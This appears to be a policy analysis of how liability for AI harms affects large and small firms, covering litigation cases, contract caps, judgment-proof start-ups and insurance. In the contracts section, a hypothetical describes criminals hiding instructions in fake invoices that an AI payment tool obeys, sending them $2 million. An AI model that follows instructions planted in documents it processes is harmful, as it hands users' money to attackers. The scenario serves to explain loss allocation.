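Much of PerceptIn's trouble came from having to satisfy different officials in different places. If a firm sells in ten countries, each with its own law, it may pay the fixed cost of compliance ten times. A single rule that replaces many can therefore reduce a firm's costs even if it adds to the firm's liability.

Nannini (2025), in *When Less Regulation Means More Complexity*, argues that the withdrawal of the EU's AI Liability Directive left companies with 27 national systems for claims outside the Product Liability Directive, each with its own approach to evidence and proof. The European Commission had described the withdrawal as a simplification. Large American companies can pay lawyers in every member state, whereas a European start-up may struggle to expand beyond its home market.

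The argument is plausible, but it rests on policy analysis, not on data about what firms spent. The directive would have let member states adopt rules more favourable to claimants, so some national differences would have remained. It would also have made it easier for victims to win, raising expected damages for every firm. A start-up that sells across the EU might still have come out ahead, but one that sells in a single country would have taken on the extra risk for little of the benefit.

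Small firms can also share the cost by buying help. Kennedy School Review proposes "compliance as a service", in which a specialist company learns the rules once and sells its knowledge to many start-ups. If 50 start-ups shared the $1 million cost equally, each would pay $20,000 plus a share of the specialist's profit. For a start-up with $5 million in revenue, that is a little over 0.4% of revenue instead of 20%. Certification schemes could work similarly. Some help may be free, because an application builder can reuse safety documents its model supplier has published.

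How much compliance help a firm can buy depends on the duty. A specialist can reuse a template for AB 2013's data summary, or an analysis of a new statute, for every client. Testing is harder to share. Hacker and Holweg recommend that the original developer test a general-purpose model under standard conditions and that the firm adapting it test the result in the setting where people will use it. A start-up adapting a model then avoids paying to repeat the developer's tests, but nobody else has tested its version. Industry surveys cited by Trebbi and colleagues suggest that most firms do not buy much help, with outside advisers accounting for only 2.8% of compliance spending in finance and 8.7% in manufacturing. Large companies with their own compliance departments may dominate those figures, so start-ups could well spend a larger share on outside advisers.

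A compliance service also does not normally take over its client's liability. Hiring a specialist to write its safety documents might help the voice-cloning company show that it took reasonable care, but the pensioner could still sue, and the company would still have to pay a lawyer.

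## Whether legal teams and deep pockets protect large firms

A company that did nothing wrong can still be sued and have to pay a lawyer to prove it. Large firms have three advantages when this happens. In-house lawyers lower the cost of each case, cash lets a firm survive a long case, and bargaining power lets it pass losses to others by contract. People who say liability protects large firms from competitors often treat these advantages as one, but some protect firms better than others.

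### In-house lawyers

A legal department is a fixed cost. Suppose a large firm's legal department costs $10 million a year and handles 500 claims, which works out to $20,000 per claim. A start-up with one similar claim might pay an outside law firm $100,000, partly because the lawyers must first learn how its product works.

Large companies also benefit from being in court often. The legal scholar Marc Galanter argued in 1974 that "repeat players" can settle the cases they expect to lose and fight the ones likely to produce a useful precedent. A large AI developer could settle with a sympathetic victim and fight another claimant's weak case through to appeal. A start-up facing its first lawsuit can't afford to litigate with future cases in mind.

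But the winner's competitors can use a precedent too. If OpenAI spent millions to establish that a model developer owes nothing for a customer's fraud, every start-up could cite the ruling for free. Start-ups can also hire law firms that have defended similar claims, and large companies hire the same firms for their biggest cases. In-house lawyers do give large firms a lasting advantage, but a small one, similar to the discount they get on office space.

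### Surviving a long case

Veoh was a video-sharing site that started about three months after YouTube. Its founder said it had 28 million users a month, and eWeek reported that it had raised about $70 million from investors. In September 2007 Universal Music Group sued Veoh over music in videos its users had uploaded. Veoh relied on the safe harbour in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which protects a website from liability for its users' uploads if, among other conditions, it removes infringing material when the copyright owner complains.

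Joshua Metzger, formerly Veoh's top lawyer, described the case in Techdirt's *Winning But Losing* (2013). Most of the early expense came from discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit when each side must hand over relevant documents. Veoh had to store every video on its system at its own cost and hand over Skype conversations. It offered to settle but did not have the cash Universal wanted. Metzger says Universal never sent a takedown notice before suing, and he believes it set out to ruin the company. He was not neutral, but the costs he describes are normal in American litigation.

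In August 2008 Universal also sued three of Veoh's investors. WilmerHale, whose lawyers had defended two of them, reports in *Judge Dismisses Shelter Capital and Spark Capital from Copyright Lawsuit* that the judge dismissed the claims against both. By then other investors had reason to stay away. Veoh's founder, Dmitry Shapiro, recalled that everyone the company talked to was "terrified of getting sued immediately" (quoted by MediaPost). He told Bigelow (2010), in *Veoh Networks’ Dmitry Shapiro Says Litigation “Choked Off Our Oxygen”*, that the company shrank in early 2009, chiefly to save money for legal fees.

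Veoh won in September 2009 and filed for bankruptcy five months later. In *UMG Recordings, Inc. v. Shelter Capital Partners LLC* (2013), the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals upheld the victory, but it also upheld the trial judge's refusal to make Universal pay Veoh's legal fees.

The lawsuit was not the only cause of Veoh's closure. Bowman (2010), in *Veoh shuts its doors*, blamed an overcrowded market in which capital was scarce, advertising had fallen short and hosting video was expensive. YouTube relied on the same safe harbour when Viacom sued it for $1 billion in 2007. Its owner, Google, reportedly spent about $100 million on the defence, more than Veoh ever raised, though YouTube was also far more popular than Veoh.

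Ross Intelligence lasted only months after it was sued. Three computer science students from the University of Toronto founded it to build an AI search engine that answered legal questions with passages from court opinions. In spring 2020 Thomson Reuters, which owns the rival service Westlaw, sued Ross for training its AI on Westlaw's headnotes, short summaries of the legal points in a case. That December, ROSS Intelligence's *Announcement* (2020) said the founders were closing the service because they could not raise another round of funding during the case.

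Insurance was paying for Ross's defence, so legal bills did not close the company. Uncertainty over the lawsuit hurt it by putting off investors and, according to LawNext's *Legal Research Company ROSS to Shut Down* (2020), getting in the way of a sale. Logue (2020), in *ROSS Intelligence Blames Thomson Reuters Lawsuit for Shutdown*, thought the company's high valuation and rapid spending had not helped either.

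Ross's founders called the suit "spurious", but the courts have so far sided with Thomson Reuters. In February 2025 a federal judge rejected Ross's defence of fair use, which permits some copying without the owner's consent. This was the first American ruling on fair use in an AI copyright case, according to Claims Journal's *Thomson Reuters Wins AI Copyright ‘Fair Use’ Ruling Against One-Time Competitor* (2025). An appeals court agreed on 29 September 2026. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case" and held that Ross had copied original material to build a direct competitor. In November Ross asked the full court to rehear the appeal, arguing that the panel had "asked the wrong question", according to Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*.

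Ross is therefore a poor example of an innocent start-up destroyed by a lawsuit, and Veoh is a much better one. But both companies failed when their investors stopped funding them. A start-up that spends more than it earns has to raise money every year or two, and Veoh's case went on for more than five years. A profitable company can wait out a case that long, and so can an unprofitable one if its investors are committed enough. Cash therefore gives large firms an advantage over thinly funded firms, but not over every new one.

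Both cases concern copyright, and much of what happened would be less likely in a misuse case. Thomson Reuters was suing a competitor, and Universal was suing a company that Metzger says threatened its business. Either could gain from the defendant's closure even if it collected no money. The pensioner has no such motive, so her lawyer would rather accept a settlement the voice-cloning company can afford than bankrupt it. Copyright owners can also claim fixed sums per work without proving any loss, whereas she has to prove hers. Ross could not easily undo its training, but a toolmaker can respond to a misuse claim by adding a consent check.

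AI firms would face discovery and delay too. A fraud victim's lawyer would want the toolmaker's safety tests, its customer records and any warnings it ignored, and the toolmaker would have to search for them. In America each side normally pays its own lawyers, so the toolmaker would lose money even if it won. In England the loser usually pays much of the winner's legal costs, which would have helped Veoh only if it had survived long enough to collect.

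### Wealth attracts lawsuits

Plaintiffs prefer defendants who can pay. American lawyers often represent victims for a share of the winnings, commonly about a third. A third of the pensioner's $15,000 is $5,000, which would not cover the cost of an expert witness. If 10,000 people had each lost that much, their claims would total $150 million and the lawyers could hope for $50 million. But if the toolmaker had only $2 million, the lawyers' share could not exceed about $667,000, for a case that might take years. They would have a strong reason to look for a way to sue the model developer instead, even though causation is harder to prove against it.

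The Character.AI cases are an example of this. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a smaller developer whose app lets people chat with invented characters, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. She also sued the company's founders and Google, which did not run the app. Google had employed the founders before they started Character.AI, and in 2024 it hired them back and licensed the company's technology in a deal reportedly worth $2.7 billion.

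Google asked the judge to dismiss the claims against it. She refused in May 2025, partly because Garcia alleged that Google had played a substantial part in integrating its own models into the app, which would make it lose a component supplier's usual protection. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families. They did not disclose the terms, so the public does not know how much of the money, if any, came from Google, and no court decided whether Google owed anything. Still, Google, a much richer company than Character.AI, had to defend claims about a product it did not sell.

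OpenAI faces more kinds of claim. Authors and record labels are among those suing technology companies over training data, and Claims Journal lists OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta among the defendants. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. Seven more suits over suicides and delusions followed in November. In December the estate of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old woman killed by her son, sued OpenAI for allegedly feeding his delusions. It also sued Microsoft, OpenAI's richer partner.

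The Adams case is the closest of these to misuse, because a person committed the crime and the victim was not the user. The others mostly concern harm to users. The number of suits against OpenAI is limited evidence that plaintiffs target wealthy firms, since ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users and OpenAI would face many claims even if plaintiffs ignored its wealth. The claims against Google and Microsoft are better evidence, because plaintiffs made a particular effort to include those firms.

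Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement is evidence that wealth helps a firm survive a lawsuit but also makes it a more attractive target. The company agreed in September 2025 to pay authors about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. Even at the usual legal minimum of $750 per work, the total would have been $375 million, enough to bankrupt almost any start-up. Anthropic raised $13 billion from investors that month and stayed in business. But the authors' lawyers would have had much less reason to pursue a developer that could never have paid.

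A rich company may also have to pay other defendants' shares of the damages. Under *joint and several liability*, a victim can collect the whole award from any one of the defendants responsible for the same harm, and that defendant can then ask the others to contribute. Suppose a jury awards $2 million and finds the toolmaker 90% responsible and the model developer 10%. The developer may have to pay all of it. It could then seek $1.8 million from the toolmaker, but it would recover nothing if the toolmaker had no money. If liability were only *several*, the developer would pay just its own $200,000, and the victim would go without the rest if the toolmaker couldn't pay.

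English law and the EU's Product Liability Directive generally use joint and several liability, but many American states have cut it back. California, for example, keeps it for financial losses such as medical bills but not for pain and suffering. In a misuse case where each defendant pays only its own share, if a jury assigns 80% of the blame to a fraudster the victim cannot find, she cannot recover that 80%. The American Law Institute's later restatement of the law on dividing damages would make a company that carelessly failed to guard against a specific crime liable for the criminal's share too, though not every state agrees.

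Joint and several liability costs wealthy firms money, but it can also make them wary of small partners. A developer that might have to pay for its customers' mistakes has good reason to demand safeguards from them, or to turn away the riskiest customers. A three-person company that builds applications may find those demands harder to meet than anything a court would require.

Victims who want compensation have reason to sue wealthy defendants, so large firms should expect more than their share of the claims worth bringing. A competitor that wants to stop a product has reason to prefer a poor defendant, because it is easier to wear down. Most misuse claims come from victims seeking compensation.

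### Passing the loss on by contract

Contracts can undo much of this. Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's statement separates duties a firm takes on voluntarily, mostly by contract, from duties the law imposes. Between companies in a supply chain, the contract usually matters more. Shoosmiths' *New tech, old law* advises treating a negligence claim against another company in the chain as a fallback.

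In English-law contracts, liability clauses typically have three parts, according to PYMNTS. One lists the losses for which liability is unlimited, another excludes liability for some losses, and a third sets a financial cap on the rest. A common cap is the amount the customer paid in the previous twelve months. OpenAI and Anthropic have used this cap in their standard terms for businesses.

Suppose an application builder rents a model for $20,000 a year and uses it in software that pays a company's invoices. Criminals hide instructions in fake invoices, the model follows those instructions, and the software sends the criminals $2 million.

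1. The builder's customer, which has lost the $2 million, claims it from the builder. The builder had accepted unlimited liability to win the contract, so it owes the full amount.
2. The builder turns to the model vendor. It must first show that the vendor broke a promise in their contract, which may be difficult if the vendor never promised that the model would resist such tricks.
3. If the builder does prove a breach, the cap limits what it can recover to $20,000.
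4. The builder bears the other $1.98 million, or 99% of the loss.

A supplier's liability cap depends on the price of the service, which has little to do with the harm. An application builder could cap its own liability to the customer at a year's fees, but the customer would then bear most of the loss. A large bank can refuse such a term, but a dental practice buying software online cannot. The loss tends to fall on whoever had the least power to negotiate. Application builders with large customers and a larger supplier are especially exposed.

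According to Farrer & Co's *Liability for AI in the supply chain*, parties are more likely to negotiate performance levels, exclusions and caps for bespoke products than for off-the-shelf ones. Small firms mostly buy off-the-shelf products. Farrer & Co also warn that a business which bases critical decisions on one may have only itself to blame if the answers are wrong. It can also be hard to work out who was at fault. Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) notes that data providers, model developers and application builders may all have influenced the same output.

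Vendors accept some losses. According to Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), UK vendors often limit what they promise about accuracy but offer indemnities, usually with limits, for intellectual property claims, data breaches and cyber incidents. An indemnity is a contractual promise to bear someone else's legal losses. Microsoft, for instance, promised in 2023 to protect paying customers from copyright claims over its AI's output. None of these indemnities is for fraud by a customer's users.

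This makes some sense, because the vendor chose the training data and is well placed to judge the copyright risk, but knows much less about whether a customer checks consent before cloning a voice. As a result, the toolmaker may have an indemnity for a claim that it copied a song but none for the pensioner's claim. For misuse, standard terms often require the customer to indemnify the vendor against claims arising from the customer's product. If the pensioner sued the model developer, the developer might recover the cost from the twelve-person toolmaker.

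Indemnities also give large vendors an advantage over small ones. Microsoft can keep a promise to cover a $2 million claim, but a start-up with six months of cash might pay nothing. Farrer & Co therefore advise customers to ask whether a vendor could meet its liabilities and whether it has insurance. Established model developers are protected from smaller competitors for as long as customers doubt that the smaller ones can pay, and a start-up can't remove that doubt by writing a better contract.

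English law sets some limits on these terms. A company cannot exclude or cap its liability for death or injury caused by its negligence, and a court can strike down other exclusions and caps in standard terms if they are unreasonable. But a small customer would have to go to court to benefit, and the rules on unreasonable terms do not cover every international contract.

British lawyers and researchers disagree about how well this works. The taskforce believes that ordinary contract law can handle AI without new principles. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies data and AI, found that the law in England and Wales offers businesses and individuals "no meaningful protection" against harm from AI assistants, according to MLex's *UK law inadequate for protection against advanced AI assistants, study finds*. Both may be right, because a court can enforce a contract that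 leaves a small business with 99% of its loss.

A contract does not bind outsiders, however, as *Mobley v. Workday* shows. Workday sells software that employers use to screen job applicants. Derek Mobley, who says employers using it rejected him for more than 100 jobs, sued Workday instead of the employers, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability. In July 2024 a federal judge in California allowed him to argue that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025 she let other applicants aged 40 and over join the age claim. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated.

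Mobley had not signed Workday's contracts with its customers, so any liability caps in them did not bind him. He also had a practical reason to sue the vendor, since one case against it could cover applicants to many employers. The case concerns discrimination, not misuse, but a fraud victim is also not a party to the vendor's contracts. If the agency argument succeeds, it will also apply to a recruitment start-up with ten employees, which would face the same kind of claim with far less money.

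### When the developer should pay

Contracts with low liability caps leave most losses with the firm that uses the AI. Economists have asked whether that firm is the best one to bear them. De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, built a mathematical model of a developer, who makes the AI, and an operator, a professional who relies on it, such as a doctor deciding whether to perform surgery.

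The operator chooses between a safe option and a risky one. The risky option is worth V to the operator, but with probability q it harms a third party by an amount H, which is greater than V. The AI predicts whether it will cause harm. With probability ρ the AI has sound information and is right. Otherwise it is guessing, and is right half the time. The chance of a correct prediction is therefore:

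ρ + (1 − ρ) / 2 = (1 + ρ) / 2

If ρ is 0.8, the AI is right 90% of the time. The operator can pay to check the AI's predictions. The developer can spend money to raise ρ, but the operator cannot see how much the developer has spent.

Making the operator liable gives it the right incentive to check, but leaves the developer little reason to spend money on accuracy that customers cannot observe. If the developer is liable instead, it invests more, and the operator checks less because someone else will pay for a mistake. De Chiara and colleagues conclude that operator liability is better only when checking by operators is essential.

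Checking becomes less valuable as AI improves. Suppose the risky option is harmful 20% of the time and the harm costs $1 million. With ρ at 0.8, an option the AI has rated safe is still harmful about 2.7% of the time, for an expected loss of $27,000. With ρ at 0.98, the probability falls to about 0.25% and the expected loss to $2,500. A thorough check that costs $5,000 could pay for itself in the first case but not in the second. The case for making the developer pay therefore gets stronger as AI becomes more reliable.

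An improvement in the technology can backfire if operators stop checking while checking is still worthwhile. Under developer liability, some operators may also avoid the AI because they expect to check too little and fear for their reputations. De Chiara and colleagues consider a compromise in which the developer pays unless the operator failed to check. This leaves even fewer situations in which operator liability is best, but a court would need to establish whether the operator had checked.

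The vendor's liability cap leaves the operator with the loss whether the AI is right 60% of the time or 99%. An indemnity does better. De Chiara and colleagues suggest that Microsoft's copyright indemnity may encourage customers to adopt its AI and commit Microsoft to making infringement less likely.

The model, however, covers mistakes by an operator who wants to avoid harm. A fraudster intends harm, so no liability rule will persuade him to check anything. Earlier work by Hay and Spier (2005), as described by De Chiara and colleagues, is more useful for misuse. It covers harm that a product's users cause to third parties. If users can pay for the harm and everyone can see how much manufacturers spend on safety, making only the users liable works best. If users cannot pay, it may be better to make the manufacturer cover the shortfall. Neither analysis covers the manufacturer's size, so a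 rule that makes economic sense for Google could be ruinous for a firm of twelve people.

### Legal costs beside other costs

How much these costs deter new firms depends on their other costs. The middle tier of the FRONTIER Act starts at $1 billion of AI spending over three years, or about $333 million a year, which is a reasonable guide to a new frontier developer's costs. The comparison here is between such a developer and an application builder with five employees. The legal figures are hypothetical and assume that each company is fighting at least one serious case.

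| | Frontier entrant | Application builder |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly spending on computing, staff and the rest | $333 million | $1 million |
| Yearly cost of defending lawsuits | $10 million | $500,000 |
| Legal costs as a share of other spending | 3% | 50% |

For the frontier entrant, lawyers cost little compared with chips and researchers. If it cannot afford $10 million a year for lawyers, it cannot afford to train a leading model. Damages could be far larger, since a settlement the size of Anthropic's would exceed the entrant's total spending over three years. Its owners should worry much more about how they obtained their training data and whether their safeguards work than about the size of their legal department.

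Defence costs alone endanger the application builder more, but most small firms never face such a case. If the builder has a 1% chance each year of a serious lawsuit that would cost $1 million in total, the expected cost is $10,000 a year, or 1% of its spending. Few founders would abandon a promising product over that. A large company with hundreds of cases can predict its legal bill and budget for it, while the builder will probably pay nothing but has a small chance of going bankrupt.

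## Firms with too little money to pay damages

The strongest argument that liability favours small firms is that bankruptcy limits what their owners can lose. If a court orders a company worth $10 million to pay $100 million, the victims will get $10 million at most. The shareholders lose their investment but keep their houses and savings, because the law does not normally make them pay the company's debts. A company worth $10 billion would have to pay the full $100 million.

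### How limited assets change a firm's costs

The standard model comes from the economist Steven Shavell. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that a firm facing damages larger than its assets acts as though the damages were only as large as its assets. Someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm has no more reason to be careful than if the harm were $30,000. If A is what the firm owns, H is the harm and p is the probability of that harm in a given year, the firm expects to pay:

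p × min(A, H)

where min(A, H) is whichever of the two is smaller.

Suppose two companies bid to supply a hospital group with an AI agent that manages patient records. Each year there is a 2% chance that criminals will hijack the agent and cause $100 million of harm to patients. A precaution that costs $0.5 million a year would halve that chance. The supplier is strictly liable.

- The company worth $10 billion expects to pay $2 million a year in damages without the precaution. With it, expected damages fall to $1 million and the total cost is $1.5 million, so the company takes the precaution.
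- The company worth $10 million expects to pay $0.2 million without the precaution. With it, expected damages fall to $0.1 million but the total cost is $0.6 million, so the company skips it.

The small company can therefore charge $1.3 million less a year and earn the same profit, even if its software is no better. This comes at the expense of the patients, who would not receive $90 million of the damages the court awarded them if the harm happened, an expected loss of $1.8 million a year.

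The precaution would cost $0.5 million and prevent $1 million of expected harm, yet the company that leaves it out is more likely to win the contract. The small company may also accept work whose expected harm exceeds its value. If the contract were worth $1 million a year before liability costs, the large company would turn it down. The small one would take it and expect to make $0.8 million, although the expected harm is $2 million. Shavell's own example is an electricity company with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars of damage.

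A firm with less than $100 million can still have a reason to be careful. The precaution cuts the chance of losing everything by one percentage point, which is worth 1% of the firm's assets, so any firm with more than $50 million will pay for it. Under negligence law, the threshold falls to $25 million, because taking reasonable care removes the whole 2% risk of having to pay damages instead of half of it. The table shows each firm's expected yearly cost, assuming the courts regard this precaution as reasonable care.

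| | Company worth $10 billion | Company worth $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, no precaution | $2 million | $0.2 million |
| Strict liability, with precaution | $1.5 million | $0.6 million |
| Negligence, no precaution | $2 million | $0.2 million |
| Negligence, with precaution | $0.5 million | $0.5 million |

Each company chooses its cheaper option, so the small company's advantage is $1.3 million under strict liability and $0.3 million under negligence. Strict liability therefore gives firms with little money a bigger advantage over large competitors than negligence does.

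The example assumes that both companies could cause the same harm. Many small firms could not cause as much harm as a large one, because they have few customers and do nothing very dangerous. A firm that can do $50,000 of harm and has $1 million in the bank will pay its victims in full, just as a large company would. The advantage goes to firms whose assets are small relative to the harm they might cause.

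### Evidence from hazardous industries

If the model is right, tougher liability should push dangerous work towards firms with few assets. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) tested this in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards* by analysing how often small firms entered American industries between 1967 and 1980, when liability law was changing. They focused on hazards that cause disease long after exposure, since the delay gives a firm time to pay out its profits and close before anyone sues. In the 2002 reprint, they linked the legal changes to substantial changes in how often small corporations entered risky sectors. They suspected that larger firms were spinning off dangerous tasks to protect their assets.

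Under that explanation, liability could produce more small firms without producing more competition. A spin-off is hardly a rival to the large firm, which can keep buying the product while the spin-off carries the risk. The timing also makes the cause hard to isolate, because Congress created a federal workplace safety regulator in 1970 and the new regulations may have changed who did dangerous work.

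The best-known example of such an arrangement involved the pesticide Kepone. Alberini and Austin (1999) recount in *Accidents Waiting to Happen* that in 1973 Allied Chemical handed production to Life Sciences Products, a small company owned and run by two former Allied employees. Allied sold it the raw materials and bought the finished pesticide. Kepone dust soon covered the factory floor, and fumes from the plant sometimes stopped traffic nearby. The Environmental Protection Agency fined Life Sciences $3.8 million, but by then the company was worth only $32, and it never paid. But a federal judge did fine Allied $13.2 million in 1976 for its own earlier discharges into the James River.

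To find out whether this was typical, Alberini and Austin compared chemical spills across American states from 1987 to 1995. Over that period, the number of states that held polluters strictly liable for cleaning up contaminated sites rose from 27 to 40, while the others relied on negligence. They found that strict liability made spills less serious, but only after they allowed for the fact that states with serious spills were more likely to adopt it in the first place. They also thought that firms were commonly leaving risky processes to smaller companies.

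The version Alberini and Austin published in 2002 is more cautious. They again found that strict liability reduced spills overall, and that smaller firms were associated with more spills in states that had it. But the number of small firms had not necessarily grown. This qualifies Ringleb and Wiggins's finding, since small firms may take on riskier work under strict liability without becoming more numerous. The overall fall in spills also means that limited assets weakened the deterrent but did not eliminate it.

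The most direct test comes from Texas, where a 2001 law removed the advantage. The law required oil and gas drillers to buy private insurance for damages beyond their own assets, according to the American Economic Association. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, found that small drillers' environmental record then improved substantially and their output fell. Most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better records. Some high-cost drilling that may have been doing more harm than good stopped.

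Small drillers had apparently been winning business partly because they could leave others to pay for the damage they caused. Insurers may also have charged small firms more than their risk justified, which could account for some of the fall in output but would not by itself explain why their environmental record improved. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that requirements of this kind may keep out some firms that ought to be in business.

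Large firms can also profit from their small competitors' inability to pay damages. ProPublica's *The Rising Cost of the Oil Industry's Slow Death* reports that big oil companies take most of the profit from a field and then sell the ageing wells, which pass through a series of ever-smaller owners. The last owner goes bankrupt, and the government has to plug the wells.

Small firms are not always more dangerous than large ones. RAND's *Are Small Businesses Riskier Than Larger Ones?* found that, among American manufacturing workplaces with fewer than 100 workers, those belonging to the smallest firms had the lowest death rates. However, most American employers must insure against workplace injuries, and the owner of a small factory often works in it and so shares the danger. A software company does not have to insure against the harm its product does to strangers, and its owner is not exposed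 to that harm.

### AI firms with little capital

A software company can reach many people with almost no assets, whereas an oil driller needs at least a rig. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (Amir, Chriki and Omer, 2024) applies Shavell's argument to start-ups that sell automated legal advice, mostly to people who cannot afford a lawyer. These firms can serve thousands of users cheaply, and a systematic error could cause far more harm than they could pay for.

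A legal start-up with $3 million and 20,000 users might have software that gives one user in 20 the wrong deadline for filing a claim. If each of those 1,000 people loses $10,000, the firm can pay less than a third of the $10 million total. A human lawyer who misread the same rule would have harmed only her own clients. The start-up may not even owe the $3 million because, as Amir and colleagues point out, many such firms disclaim liability in their terms of service by calling their advice "legal information".

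The sums are similar when the harm comes from misuse rather than a malfunction. If the voice-cloning company has $2 million, it can lose no more than that, even if fraudsters use its tool to steal $150 million. The $200,000 consent check would cost a tenth of what the company owns, so under strict liability it would be worth buying only if it cut the chance of such a fraud by more than ten percentage points. For the public, the check would be worth its cost if it cut that chance by more than about 0.13 points.

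A smaller developer that releases a model for anyone to download may be in a more extreme position. It can't see who uses the model or take it back, and the harm a criminal does with it is unrelated to the developer's revenue, which may be zero.

Deployers benefit much less from limited liability. The harm a dental practice's booking chatbot can do is usually small enough for the practice to pay for. A dentist who has not set up a company has no limited liability, so she could lose her house to a large claim.

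Size thresholds make the problem worse. Laws such as California's SB 53 exempt small developers from the duty to plan for catastrophic risks, and so rely more on the threat of being sued, which is weakest against firms with few assets.

### Whether frontier developers could pay

Even a very rich company may be unable to pay for a large enough harm. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, argued that frontier developers are "judgment-proof to an extent", so liability for a catastrophe would not make them careful enough. If so, they would have the same reason to neglect precautions as the small company in the hospital example.

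A year later, Trout (2025) checked his earlier view against the companies' finances in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* and partly changed his mind. He asked which AI companies could survive a bill of $20 billion, which he took to be about the most that commercial insurers could cover. He judged that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon almost certainly could, since each had net assets and yearly revenue in the hundreds of billions, and that Mistral, Cohere, Imbue and Scale AI probably could not. He was uncertain about OpenAI and Anthropic, because they would have to raise the money from investors, who might panic. He concluded that other pressures, such as the race for market share, probably distort frontier developers' behaviour more than a lack of assets does. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has an interest in AI insurance, so his conclusion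 is more credible because it weakens one of the main arguments for making developers buy it.

Trout's figures are from 2025, and these companies' finances change quickly. He reports that OpenAI's revenue grew from $200 million in 2022 to $3.7 billion in 2024, and that the company projected $13 billion for 2025. But according to one report, OpenAI lost $5 billion in 2024, and its own projections implied it could lose up to $14 billion in 2026. A company losing money at that rate could not easily find $20 billion from its own resources.

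A catastrophe could cost much more than that. Suppose one caused $1 trillion of harm. A developer worth $500 billion and one worth $5 billion would both lose everything, so the smaller one would no longer have an advantage in proportion to its size. The larger one would still have more reason to be careful. If a safety programme costs $1 billion a year and cuts the yearly chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, it saves the larger developer $5 billion in expected losses and the smaller one $50 million, so only the larger would pay for it. Neither would pay $6 billion a year for the same reduction in risk, although the public would gain $10 billion from it.

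### What small firms still have to lose

In the model, a firm's owners can lose only its current assets. In fact, they can also lose the future profits they expect. If the hospital supplier has $10 million today and its founders expect future profits worth another $60 million, they stand to lose $70 million. That is more than the $50 million at which the precaution pays for itself, so they would take it.

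This fear of losing the company does not always make firms safer. Trout describes work by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric, who found that the effect depends on what is most likely to put the firm out of business. A firm that mainly fears a lawsuit may take even more care than it should. A firm that mainly fears running out of money takes less care than Shavell's model predicts, because spending on safety makes the money run out sooner. Trout thinks most AI start-ups are more afraid of falling behind their competitors than of a rare disaster. A profitable application builder with a steady business has more to protect than a start-up with six months of cash.

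Founders may also have personal assets at stake. Limited liability protects them as shareholders, but not from claims over their own wrongdoing, such as Megan Garcia's claims against the founders of Character.AI.

Customers can also take away the advantage by refusing to buy from a firm that could not pay. According to Trout, developers can hardly sell to large businesses without general liability and cyber insurance. In the hospital example, full cover without the precaution would cost at least $2 million a year, ten times what the small company expects to pay in damages if it stays uninsured. Nine-tenths of the premium would go towards damages it would otherwise never pay, so Shavell expects such firms to avoid insurance unless somebody insists on it. A hospital group can insist before it buys, but the pensioner had no such chance because she was never the toolmaker's customer. Pressure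 from customers is therefore a weaker safeguard against misuse, since the victims are often not customers.

A firm must pay its lawyers even if its victims never collect anything. A company worth $10 million that faced a $300,000 claim would pay the damages in full and perhaps as much again in legal fees. But if a case would bankrupt a company anyway, legal fees add nothing to the owners' losses and only reduce what is left for the victims. Lawyers who work for a share of the winnings may not bring such a case.

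A court may make shareholders pay a company's debts, which is called "piercing the corporate veil". American courts rarely do this just because a company has too little money. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a man had divided his taxis among ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance. New York's highest court held that this alone did not make him personally liable to an injured pedestrian.

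Victims often do better by suing the parent company for its own conduct. In *Vedanta v. Lungowe* (2019), the UK Supreme Court let Zambian villagers sue the British parent of a copper mine, partly because it had arguably taken responsibility for the mine's environmental standards. A large AI developer that moved a risky product into a subsidiary but kept control of the product's safety could face a similar claim. An independent start-up has no parent to sue, and its investors are usually not liable if they did nothing wrong themselves.

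### Which harms favour which firms

The answer depends on how large the harm is compared with what each firm owns. The table shows expected damages for the two hospital suppliers if neither takes precautions and the yearly probability of harm is 2%.

| Harm | Company worth $10 million | Company worth $10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| $100 million | $200,000 | $2 million |
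| $100 billion | $200,000 | $200 million |

If damages are $1 million, both companies can pay, so the small one gains no advantage from having less money. Legal fees and other fixed costs then favour the large company. Most ordinary claims, including one for a single $15,000 fraud, are small enough for both companies to pay.

A mass fraud through a cheap application could easily do $100 million of harm. Liability for that much harm favours the small company, provided that its customers don't demand insurance and its owners don't expect large future profits.

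If damages were $100 billion, both companies would go bankrupt, and each expects to lose 2% of what it owns. The small company still has far less at stake in dollars. But a company worth $10 million can't train a frontier model, so it competes with the large one only if it can do comparable damage with a model somebody else built.

Even in the middle range, a small company loses the advantage if it succeeds. Once it is worth more than $50 million, it has reason to pay for the precaution, and at $100 million it owes its victims as much as any competitor would.

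## What AI liability insurance covers and who can buy it

A firm with assets to lose can protect them by buying liability insurance. It pays a yearly premium, and if a victim wins in court, the insurer pays the damages up to the policy's limit. A small company should gain more from this than a large one, because damages of $10 million would bankrupt a company worth $5 million but take only 0.1% of the value of a company worth $10 billion. Lior argues in *Innovating Liability* that liability insurance encourages innovation because it lets the makers of a new technology hedge their risks.

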